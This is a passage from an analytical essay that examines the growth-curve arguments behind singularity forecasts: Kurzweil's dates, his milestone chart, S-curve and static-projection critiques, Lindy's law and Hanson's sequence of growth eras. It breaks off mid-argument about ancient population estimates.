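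This is a stronger argument than extending the curve of one technology, because the trend had already continued through four changes of method. Kurzweil also gives a good example of experts going wrong by assuming a constant rate of progress. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. But if output doubles every year, the genome is complete in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly early.

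The law is supposed to apply to all information technologies, and Kurzweil's 2005 book contains more than forty graphs to support it. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that he seems to have chosen his examples selectively and leaves out the many technologies that did not follow the law. This is a serious problem for the claim that acceleration is a general law, but it matters less for the 2045 date, which rests mainly on computing.

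When Kurzweil plotted the 49 machines on a logarithmic axis, he expected a straight line and got one that bent upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explains the bend with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

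dW/dt = cW

So far this is ordinary exponential growth. But as computers improve, people also spend more on them. If spending, N, grows exponentially and multiplies the amount of computing that goes into research, then

dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate of knowledge is now cN, which itself rises exponentially, and W becomes doubly exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints multiplies out to an exponential of t², which is slower, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) That curve is

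log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, falling to eight months by 2049.

In his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil favoured the equation dA/dt = A log A. It gives the same kind of curve, but the acceleration comes from A itself and not from a separate rise in spending. His date of 2045 hardly depends on whether that equation is right, because his threshold is a finite level, which a curve can reach whether or not it later goes to infinity.

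### From one brain to 2045

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity to turn the curve into dates. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would first buy that much computing in late 2023. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, or 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, which $1,000 would first buy in 2049.

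In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept the method and changed some of the numbers. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he estimates that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, though he mentions that some estimates are a hundred times lower. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020.

He recognised that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected working models of the rest by the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, which is the source of his 2029 date. In the test, a judge holds a written conversation with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

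Kurzweil's argument about software is less rigorous than his argument about hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, points out that he describes knowledge of the brain as growing exponentially but never translates that growth into a timeline. His argument doesn't establish that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought that a "complexity brake" would slow research on the brain as it advanced.

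AI Impacts also explains how the book arrives at 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new hardware can perform 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new hardware can perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all those brains.

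Kurzweil places the singularity at the second of these dates because he thinks matching humanity's total brainpower in the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds this unexplained. A billionfold excess over that brainpower might serve as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it gives no reason to expect the disruption in that year rather than ten years earlier. This seems to me the weakest step in the calculation, because choosing between the two levels moves the date by more than a decade and no data bear on the choice.

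### The dates since 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates, writing that "we have kept on schedule" and still expecting the singularity around 2045. He now describes it as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor for how hard such a change is to understand in advance.

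On the radio programme Science Friday the same year, he said AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but he was "sticking with" 2045. He was more cautious about the near term on the Moonshots podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. Elon Musk had predicted artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in all areas, for 2026. Kurzweil thought that by then people would see much that resembled it but would not be convinced, and that they would agree by 2029.

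Kurzweil's reasons for his dates have changed more than the dates themselves. In 2005 he expected human-level software to come from brain scans. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he cites large language models such as GPT-4, along with new algorithms and large data sets, as evidence of progress. If machines do match people by 2029, that will support his date but only partly support his original argument for it.

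Kurzweil's recent account also gives less attention to the rising growth rate. The 2024 book describes computing per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, and on Science Friday he called the line "absolutely straight". He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every 16 months if the comparison runs to 2023, where his graph ends. In 2005 he had said that the power of information technologies doubled about every year, which would have given a factor of roughly 260,000. By his own figures, the price of computing has fallen quickly, but more slowly than that rate implied. AI developers can make up for some of the shortfall by spending more, so it weakens his forecast for 2029 less than his forecast for 2045.

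### How much the threshold matters

If a quantity starts at A₀ and doubles every D years, it reaches a level M after

D × log₂(M/A₀) years

Kurzweil defends his forecast by arguing that errors of several orders of magnitude shift his dates by relatively few years. He is right as long as doubling times stay short. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thought, the forecast is delayed by about ten doublings, since 1,000 is about 2^10. With a doubling every year, that is ten years.

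The doubling time is a riskier assumption than the threshold, because an error in it lengthens the whole wait proportionally instead of adding a fixed number of years. The table starts from Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020 and shows when $1,000 would buy 10^26, the level he needs for 2045 if the world spends a trillion dollars a year.

| Doubling time | Date when $1,000 buys 10^26 | Delay if the threshold is 1,000 times higher |
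|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2045 | 7 years |
| 1 year | 2053 | 10 years |
| 16 months | 2064 | 13 years |
| 2 years | 2086 | 20 years |

Lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 16 delays the date by eleven years, slightly more than a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would. Even with a doubling every year, as in the first row, the curve reaches the threshold eight years after 2045. The 2045 date therefore depends on a doubling time that keeps shrinking, while a straight line on a logarithmic axis has a constant one. To keep 2045 with steady growth, Kurzweil would need a lower threshold or much higher spending.

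### The "knee of the curve"

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that technological change is reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. He marks the knee on a graph where a nearly flat line turns upwards.

An exponential curve has no point where growth takes off. Its percentage growth rate is the same everywhere, and where it seems to bend depends on where the graph ends. If the vertical axis just fits the last value, the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. With yearly doublings, a graph that ends in 2005 seems to take off around 2002. If the same curve is extended to 2045, it seems to take off around 2042, and 2005 is in the flat part. Philip Winston, whose drawings appear in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, showed this by extending a curve ten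 years at a time. Each time, the part that had looked vertical became flat and a new vertical part appeared at the end.

Kurzweil's own examples suggest a better way to interpret the knee of the curve. In one, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and kill the fish. The pads grow no faster in percentage terms at the end, but the owner notices them then because the lake has a fixed size. Similarly, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, and a decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. The public noticed only the second fourfold increase. An exponential trend can therefore start to matter at a particular moment, but that moment depends on something outside the curve, such as the size of a lake or the power of a brain. The knee is then just another threshold,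 and the shape of the graph is no evidence that it is near.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil also claims that technical progress as a whole is accelerating. He measures it by the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, which he says doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's pace. This total seems to come from applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20,460 years. Continuous growth would give about 15,000.

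A chart called "Countdown to Singularity" is meant to show the acceleration over a much longer period by plotting milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic. Two billion years separate the first life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

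The line on Kurzweil's chart describes growth faster than exponential, though he presents it as exponential. A rate that had always doubled every decade would have been about 10^30 times slower a thousand years ago, and the chart shows no such change. At both ends of the line, the gap between one milestone and the next is roughly half the time that remained until the chart was drawn. If every gap follows this rule, milestones become more frequent without limit as they approach that date. The rate then follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day from which Kurzweil counted back. Roodman's graph also has a date of infinity, 2047, but that date came from a statistical fit.

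Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who blogs at The Technium, points out that the chart stops about thirty years before the present. When the political blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to his own day, he found that it put the singularity at that moment. If each milestone arrives after half the time left before the singularity, one from ten years ago should have been followed by another five years later, and one from last month by another within about two weeks. Kelly argues that the singularity is always near, whenever someone draws the chart, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

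Kelly overstates the case when he says that any double-logarithmic graph will show a singularity at the present. If milestones had come once a century throughout history, every gap would be 100 years and the line would be horizontal. A sloping line does mean that the listed events get closer together, but this may be only because of how people make lists.

Imagine a world in which people make exactly one important invention every year, with no acceleration at all. A historian cannot list them all, and recent ones seem more significant to her, so she chooses these:

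| Listed invention (years ago) | Years until the next on the list | Equally important inventions left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 799 |
| 800 | 400 | 399 |
| 400 | 200 | 199 |
| 200 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 50 | 25 | 24 |

On Kurzweil's axes, the first two columns form a perfectly straight line, although the true rate of invention never changed. A historian with the same habits who lived 800 years earlier would have got the same line, except that it would point to her own time.

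Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He says the trend does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources show the same smooth acceleration. The sources include *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The physicist Theodore Modis grouped entries from such lists into 28 clusters, which also fall near a straight line.

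Using fifteen lists is a good answer to anyone who suspects Kurzweil of choosing events to fit. Averaging them removes their individual quirks, but not a bias that all the compilers share. The compilers lived at about the same time, knew recent history best, and had far more evidence about the last few centuries than about the Stone Age. The lists also aren't all independent, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own.

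A list of milestones made in 1800 could help show whether milestones really bunch towards our own time or only seem to because people favour recent events. If the bunching is real, the last gaps on that list should still be around a century long, whereas recency bias would leave gaps of only a few years. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since growth in population and output also sped up over the long run, and those measures don't depend on which events people find memorable. But the chart is persuasive because its line is straight, and biased lists would produce the same straight line.

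Modis himself rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from the trend. According to a student page at Stanford, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, he argues that growth that looks exponential at first usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

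## The case that the curves are static projections

A government can estimate the extra revenue from a higher cigarette tax by multiplying the increase by the number of packets smokers buy now. Economists call this a static estimate because it holds behaviour fixed. A dynamic estimate allows for smokers who would cut down, quit or buy cigarettes abroad. Critics of singularity forecasts object to fitted growth curves for a similar reason. The forecaster works out how a society grew in the past, then assumes it will follow the same rule when it is many times larger.

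The comparison is a little unfair because hyperbolic curves include feedback and the tax estimate does not. Only the form of the hyperbolic equation and its constants, r and k, are static.

The critique has no single founding text, but the systems theorist Graeme Snooks comes close to making this critique. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he accuses Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism, the belief that history follows laws which reveal its future, and calls for a more dynamic model. Other critics make narrower objections, which people often conflate even though any one could be right while the others are wrong. Some argue that the constants change as a society grows. Others argue that one variable cannot represent a civilisation with many interacting parts, or that the equation omits forces that slow growth because those forces were too weak to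 show in past data.

### Constants that change

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a trend, unlike a universal law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. His example was population growth, which he thought could change within a decade after following the same trend for thousands of years. Von Foerster published his curve in 1960, and the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968.

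*The Poverty of Historicism* also distinguishes technological predictions, which describe what will happen if people take certain steps, from prophecies of events that nobody can prevent. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. Von Foerster's date was a technological prediction, since he published it to persuade people to change the constants.

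The economist Robert Lucas made a more technical version of this argument in 1976, when he criticised the models that governments used to plan economic policy. The constants in those models came from past data, so they reflected how people behaved under past policies. When a government changed its policy, people changed their behaviour, and the constants changed too. In a growth curve, r and k likewise summarise many decisions, such as how many children people have and how much they spend on research.

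Growth itself can alter those decisions. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that population growth slowed mainly because higher living standards gave people things they would rather do than raise more children. Only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, limited births by national law. He sees a similar pattern in American road deaths, which rose exponentially until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. He thinks society unconsciously regulates itself. Better roads and safer cars seem a simpler explanation, but in either case people responded to the growth and changed its course.

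A small change in a constant can be enough to remove a singularity. In the example used earlier, A starts at 1, r is 2 and k is 0.1, so A becomes infinite in year 10. Suppose instead that k falls by a fixed percentage every year:

| Yearly fall in k | A after 3 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | Infinite in year 10 |
| 5% | 1.39 | Infinite in year 14 |
| 10% | 1.35 | Levels off just below 20 |
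| 20% | 1.28 | Levels off at 1.8 |

After three years, the first three curves are within about 6% of one another, even though one of them reaches infinity seven years later and another never does.

Advocates of the hyperbola can answer that k is more likely to depend on the size of the economy than on the calendar. If k falls by 10% each time A doubles, the equation keeps the same form with r at about 1.85, and A becomes infinite in year 12. Removing the singularity would require k to halve with each doubling, which would lower r to 1. Sandberg concludes from the models he surveyed that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

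Growth can keep accelerating even if the constants change, but the predicted date becomes unreliable. Bellina and colleagues point out that the fitted year can vary substantially depending on where the data end, as we would expect if the constants were drifting. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that a deterministic growth law does not show how uncertain its predicted date is.

Roodman largely concedes the point in his post for Open Philanthropy. His simulations let labour, capital and natural resources vary, but he fixes the numbers that govern how they vary, such as the rate at which output damages the environment. He also leaves out how people respond to changing circumstances. He therefore treats his results as evidence of a tendency to diverge, and does not expect the economy to follow any particular path he simulated. This part of the critique seems the hardest to answer,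 but it applies just as much to a forecast of steady 3% growth, which also holds the growth rate fixed.

### One variable for a whole society

A technological singularity would involve a whole civilisation, but a curve shows only one quantity. *Life Before Earth* (2013), a paper on the evolution of complexity, objects on these grounds to predictions that rely on computer speed, arguing that growth in particular technologies is not the same as growth in the complexity of civilisation as a whole. Yet the paper also relies on a single curve when it extrapolates the number of scientific publications backwards and dates the origin of science to 1710, almost seventy years after Galileo died.

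Forecasters may also be biased in which quantity they choose, as Alexander Chislenko argued in a 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas, reprinted in Brin, Broderick and colleagues' *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013). He recalled that forecasters first plotted population, then turned to energy use when population growth slowed, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko suggested that people pay most attention to a quantity when it is about to peak, and that all of history then looks like preparation for its explosion. He had also once extrapolated his son's growth, working out with him how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

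One slow part of the economy can hold back the rest. Fisher and Severini describe work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on bottlenecks, in which weak innovation in one sector slows every sector that depends on it, and these then slow others. Suppose each unit of output needs one unit of computing and one of electricity. If computing grows hyperbolically but electricity grows by 2% a year, output will soon grow by only 2% a year too.

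Roodman replies that his single-variable curve has more theory behind it than it seems to. He contrasts it with a forecast of US coronavirus deaths by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The IHME took a hump-shaped curve from the experience of Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to American data and projected it forward, without modelling how the virus spread between people. Roodman's hyperbola is mathematically a special case of standard models of economic growth, in which labour, capital, skills and technology produce output.

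He also studied models that keep those inputs separate. If output feeds back into all of them, including technology, each input either goes to infinity in finite time or dwindles towards zero. Under broadly plausible assumptions, they usually go to infinity, so adding variables doesn't by itself remove the singularity. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a similar result, in which one equation for population and another for technology produce a hyperbola that accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. Ending the period in 1962, six years before the growth rate peaked, improves the fit.

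The link to standard theory is looser than "special case" suggests. In Solow's model, technology grows at a fixed rate and growth does not explode. Roodman acknowledges that inputs growing at a fixed rate can prevent an explosion if they are important enough.

The objection to using a single variable is therefore too strong. One variable can represent many if they rise together, as population and technology did for most of history. It no longer represents them when they diverge, as population and output have since people in richer countries began having fewer children. To rely on this objection, a critic has to name the input that will lag behind and show that the economy cannot do without it.

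### Brakes too weak to see

Modis has spent much of his career fitting logistic curves. He argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and he tries to work out how much growth each one has left.

Modis compares an S-curve with the exponential it follows at the beginning. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks would be hard to miss. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore be below 13% of its ceiling, with at least a sevenfold increase to come.

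In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis uses Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" to set an upper limit on further growth. He takes the knee to be the point at which a trend begins to have a serious effect on society. He argues that a trend can't reach this point below about 10% of its ceiling, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of a full-grown tree is still vulnerable to rabbits. His examples allow slightly lower percentages. By the early 1930s cars had replaced almost all the horses that Americans used for personal transport, but the country's cumulative oil production was only about 7% of the ceiling he calculates for it, which left room for a fourteenfold increase. Modis concludes that any exponential trend now nearing its knee can grow by another seven to ten times, and he cannot think of one for which that would be alarming.

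The lower limit is roughly right, but the upper one depends on the comparison with seedlings, and Modis's own figures for computer chips contradict it. He put the number of transistors on a microprocessor in 2012 at about 12.5% of its ceiling. If the number doubled every two years, it would have passed 10% of the ceiling less than a year earlier. By his rule, microprocessors could not have had a serious effect on society before about 2011, when billions of people already had mobile phones. The ceiling was also too low. It allowed at most eight times the 2012 number of transistors, and Intel was then about to release a chip with 3.1 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion.

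The bend in an S-curve is also harder to spot than Modis's 15% gap implies. A forecaster does not know which exponential the S-curve started along, so she fits a new one to the data, and it partly absorbs the slowdown. Each of these four curves starts at 1 and reaches 7.39 in year 20:

| Ceiling | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 60 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.81 | 7.39 | 46 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 7.39 | 83 | 100 |
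| 1,000 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 292 | 958 |
| None (exponential) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 403 | 22,026 |

For the first twenty years, no two of the curves differ by more than 3.5%. Von Foerster's population estimates typically differed from his curve by about 7%, so data of that quality are too imprecise to distinguish a ceiling of 50 from no ceiling. Yet by year 20 the lowest curve has already reached 15% of its ceiling, past the point at which Modis expects the difference to be obvious. Similarly, a fitted exponential matched Modis's own oil data about as well as the S-curve did until 1951, when production had reached around 20% of the ceiling.

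Modis also gives two ceilings for world population. His S-curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion people. When he fits the same equation to estimates at fifty-year intervals from the year 0 to 2000, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, which the population would reach around the year 2700. He says that the population has reached 23% of this ceiling, but six billion is only about a third of one per cent of it. He gives the higher figure an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, with 90% confidence, so it could range from about 440 billion to 3 trillion, which excludes the lower ceiling. Modis suggests that both could be right if further S-curves follow the present one.

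*An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), a review of the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil's book *Growth*, recounts a smaller example from Smil. Earlier writers had fitted an S-curve to the number of works Mozart composed before he died at 35. They concluded that he must have written 18 unpublished pieces as an infant and had used up 91% of his creativity by the time he died. Smil fitted four other curves closely to the same list of works, and their projections for Mozart at 50 ranged from fewer than 800 compositions to more than 1,300. Smil thinks growth curves have some predictive power for repeatable, well-understood processes such as the growth of bacteria, but that extrapolating from early data is dangerous for cities, economies and civilisations.

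The static-projection critique is a good objection to singularity forecasts, but it counts equally against forecasts of a plateau. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fits a logistic and an exponential curve to the same series of historical milestones. The logistic curve puts 1990 almost exactly halfway to the ceiling, so change should now be slowing. The exponential curve is compatible with an approaching singularity.

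Modis's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2005 he expected internet use in the United States to stop at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that it is now around 92% and still rising, though they add that he never meant the figure to be scientific. His AIDS forecast was much more accurate. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and by about 1995 it had leveled off close to that figure. S-curves can work, but you can't tell when to trust one from how well it fits the early data.

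### Reasons for expecting a slowdown

Kurzweil expects new S-curves to keep replacing old ones. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that the overall trend will also flatten, but thinks this will happen so long after the singularity that it won't matter. Modis answers that successive S-curves can form a larger S-curve, with periods of slow growth between the smaller ones. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find.

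In Modis's scheme, successive waves become shorter as the larger curve approaches its ceiling. He estimates that if a computer maker's models change three times as fast as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes shorter gaps between advances as evidence of acceleration. The two men can therefore make opposite forecasts from the same observation, and they need other evidence to settle the matter.

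Paul Allen tried to explain what would cause a slowdown in a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves and excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*. His "complexity brake" is the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Breakthroughs are also unpredictable. Allen expected the brain to be an extreme case, so he did not expect progress toward human-level software to keep pace with faster computers.

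Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, and argued that the brain consists largely of repeated patterns. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, so the size of the genome doesn't show how hard the brain is to explain. Part of the dispute is now irrelevant, because AI developers have made rapid progress with large language models without first working out how the brain operates. Allen may have been right about neuroscience but wrong to think that AI progress depended on it.

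The complexity brake lowers r in the growth equation, because each advance makes the next one harder. Evidence for this kind of effect extends well beyond brain research. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That alone doesn't make r less than 1, since a growing economy can also pay for more researchers. People can test Allen's argument by measuring how much research each advance takes, without waiting for the curve to bend.

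The astrophysicist Piet Hut bases his argument on the infinity that the curves predict. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), he writes that in physics, a prediction that involves dividing by zero is a sign that new laws will take over. Early models of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus like planets. Physicists calculated that the electrons would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance with infinitely strong attraction. Rather than conclude that atoms were singularities, physicists developed quantum theory. Hut's other example is the infinite density that general relativity predicts at the centre of a black hole.

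Hut's examples are less alike than he suggests. The planetary model of the atom was wrong about every atom from the start, whereas general relativity is very accurate outside a black hole and probably fails only deep inside. An infinity shows that a theory fails somewhere, but not how far from the infinity it starts to fail. Moore's law, his main technological example, describes exponential growth, which doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

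Ord defends the hyperbola as a theory of the more successful kind. A model can have a limited range, he argues, and still predict a great deal within it. Suppose that the curve from the earlier example has a ceiling of 1,000:

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000)

When A is 10, the brake reduces growth by only 1%. A takes nine years to rise from 1 to 10, eleven months to go from 10 to 100, and seven weeks to go from 100 to 900, after which it levels off. The simple hyperbola correctly predicts explosive growth, with a date that is off by about a month, but wrongly predicts that A becomes infinite. With a ceiling of 5, however, the growth rate never exceeds 12.5% a year, and A needs 13 years to reach 4.

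The curves omit the limits that would eventually slow growth. This is a decisive objection to predicting literally infinite growth, which hardly anyone believes in, but only a possible objection to predicting explosive growth. Whether growth could become explosive before it slows depends on how high the limits are, which cannot be determined from early data.

### When the curve will bend

In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple "resistive term" in the equation would remove any singularity. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but wondered what form this resistance would take. He wrote that some barriers people regard as immovable might turn out to be misconceptions.

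Scott Alexander takes up the same question in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten into a sigmoid, or S-curve, but denies that this helps anyone predict when. His examples are forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would steady, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to data on AI capabilities from the research organisation METR and predicted a slowdown. The next model released was above their curve.

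Alexander chose these examples because they support his point, but he also describes a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and no country saw enough reason to pay for something faster. He thinks the best way to predict such a limit is to understand the process behind the trend.

When nobody understands the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He compares it to coming across a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to be at the very beginning or end of the cycle, so the next eruption is probably minutes away, not millennia. Under his assumptions, the chance that a trend which has lasted T years will continue for at least another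 s years is

T/(T + s)

Dating the current run of AI progress from 2019, he gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. (He calls the seven years an average, but under this formula the average is infinite.)

The rule would have done badly with von Foerster's curve. By 1960 the hyperbola had matched population estimates for nearly two thousand years, so the formula gives only about a 0.5% chance that the pattern would end within ten years, as it did. Population doublings may be a better unit than years for growth that speeds up, but using them raises the chance to only about 7%.

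One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but there is reason to expect more. Alexander's visitor comes across the geyser at random, whereas forecasters choose a trend because it has become dramatic. If Chislenko is right that they tend to notice a quantity shortly before it peaks, Lindy's law will overestimate how much longer the trend will last. The examples of birth rates and solar power suggest the opposite, so the size of this bias is unclear.

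Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level has to offer a model of the slowdown or explain why Lindy's law does not apply. That is a fair demand of people who simply repeat that all exponentials flatten. But forecasters who name a date for the singularity also have to show that the constraints on growth will stay weak until then, and they can't do that with a curve fitted to the period before those constraints took hold.

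## One curve or several growth eras

Advocates of the hyperbola think one process has been speeding up growth since at least the start of farming, and they treat the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from the curve. Many historians instead describe a few long eras, each with its own typical growth rate and a fairly rapid change to the next. If these historians are right, the acceleration of the last three centuries may have been a single event, and extending a curve through it would be a mistake.

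### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson turned the second description into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. He fitted it to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most of them DeLong's. In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials:

Y = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t) + …

Each term has a constant growth rate. The slowest-growing term is the largest at first, and the faster ones start tiny and overtake it in turn. Four terms matched the estimates with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

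One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't correspond to any recognisable era. It is there because the change from farming to industry took longer than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a version with three terms, which combines an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Setting a to 1 gives the plain sum, and lowering a makes the change more gradual. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When the new mode is a hundredth of the size of the old one, its weight is less than 0.002% at a = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, and 39% at a = 0.094, his estimate for industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it, whereas farming and industry helped each other to grow.

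| Era | Doubling time, four-term version | Doubling time, three-term version | When it became the largest term (three-term version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson then asks what would happen if the economy changed mode again. In the three-term version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He also compares hunting with an earlier era, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. A similar jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode could appear within a century.

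The forecast is much less precise than it looks. The four-term version fits almost as well, and its past jumps imply a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's sample dates for the change run from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and on which earlier era he uses as a guide.

He also tested both versions on data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-term version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. Fitted to the full record, it has since erred in the other direction. Its formula gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years in 2020, but by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double after 2000. (DeLong's series includes an allowance for better products, which explains only part of the gap.)

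Roodman objects that the sum-of-exponentials model, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. Traced back from 1903, the 15-year mode would have been about 10^38 times smaller in the year 1, or far less than a cent. Hanson's interpretation is more plausible: a new mode cannot begin until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. But then the model only describes the eras and doesn't explain when the next one can start.

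### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all rely on a small number of guesses about how many people lived in the distant past. Roodman notes that published series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. But their authors have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The most widely used source is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They defended their early estimates by writing "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", which Roodman quotes in his post for Open Philanthropy.

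The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, the uncertainty is 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

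Hanson's earliest figures are weaker still. He replaced the older guesses with about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman points out that the first number comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second appears to contain an arithmetical error. Kenneth Weiss calculated it by multiplying a population density by an area, but the correct product is 9.65 million. Since the usual estimate for 10,000 BC is 4 million, the corrected figure would mean that the population had more than halved by then.

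The farming era matters most to the dispute, because the hyperbola requires growth to have sped up during it and Hanson's model does not. The standard figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. They imply that growth roughly doubled after the year 1, but this depends heavily on the middle figure:

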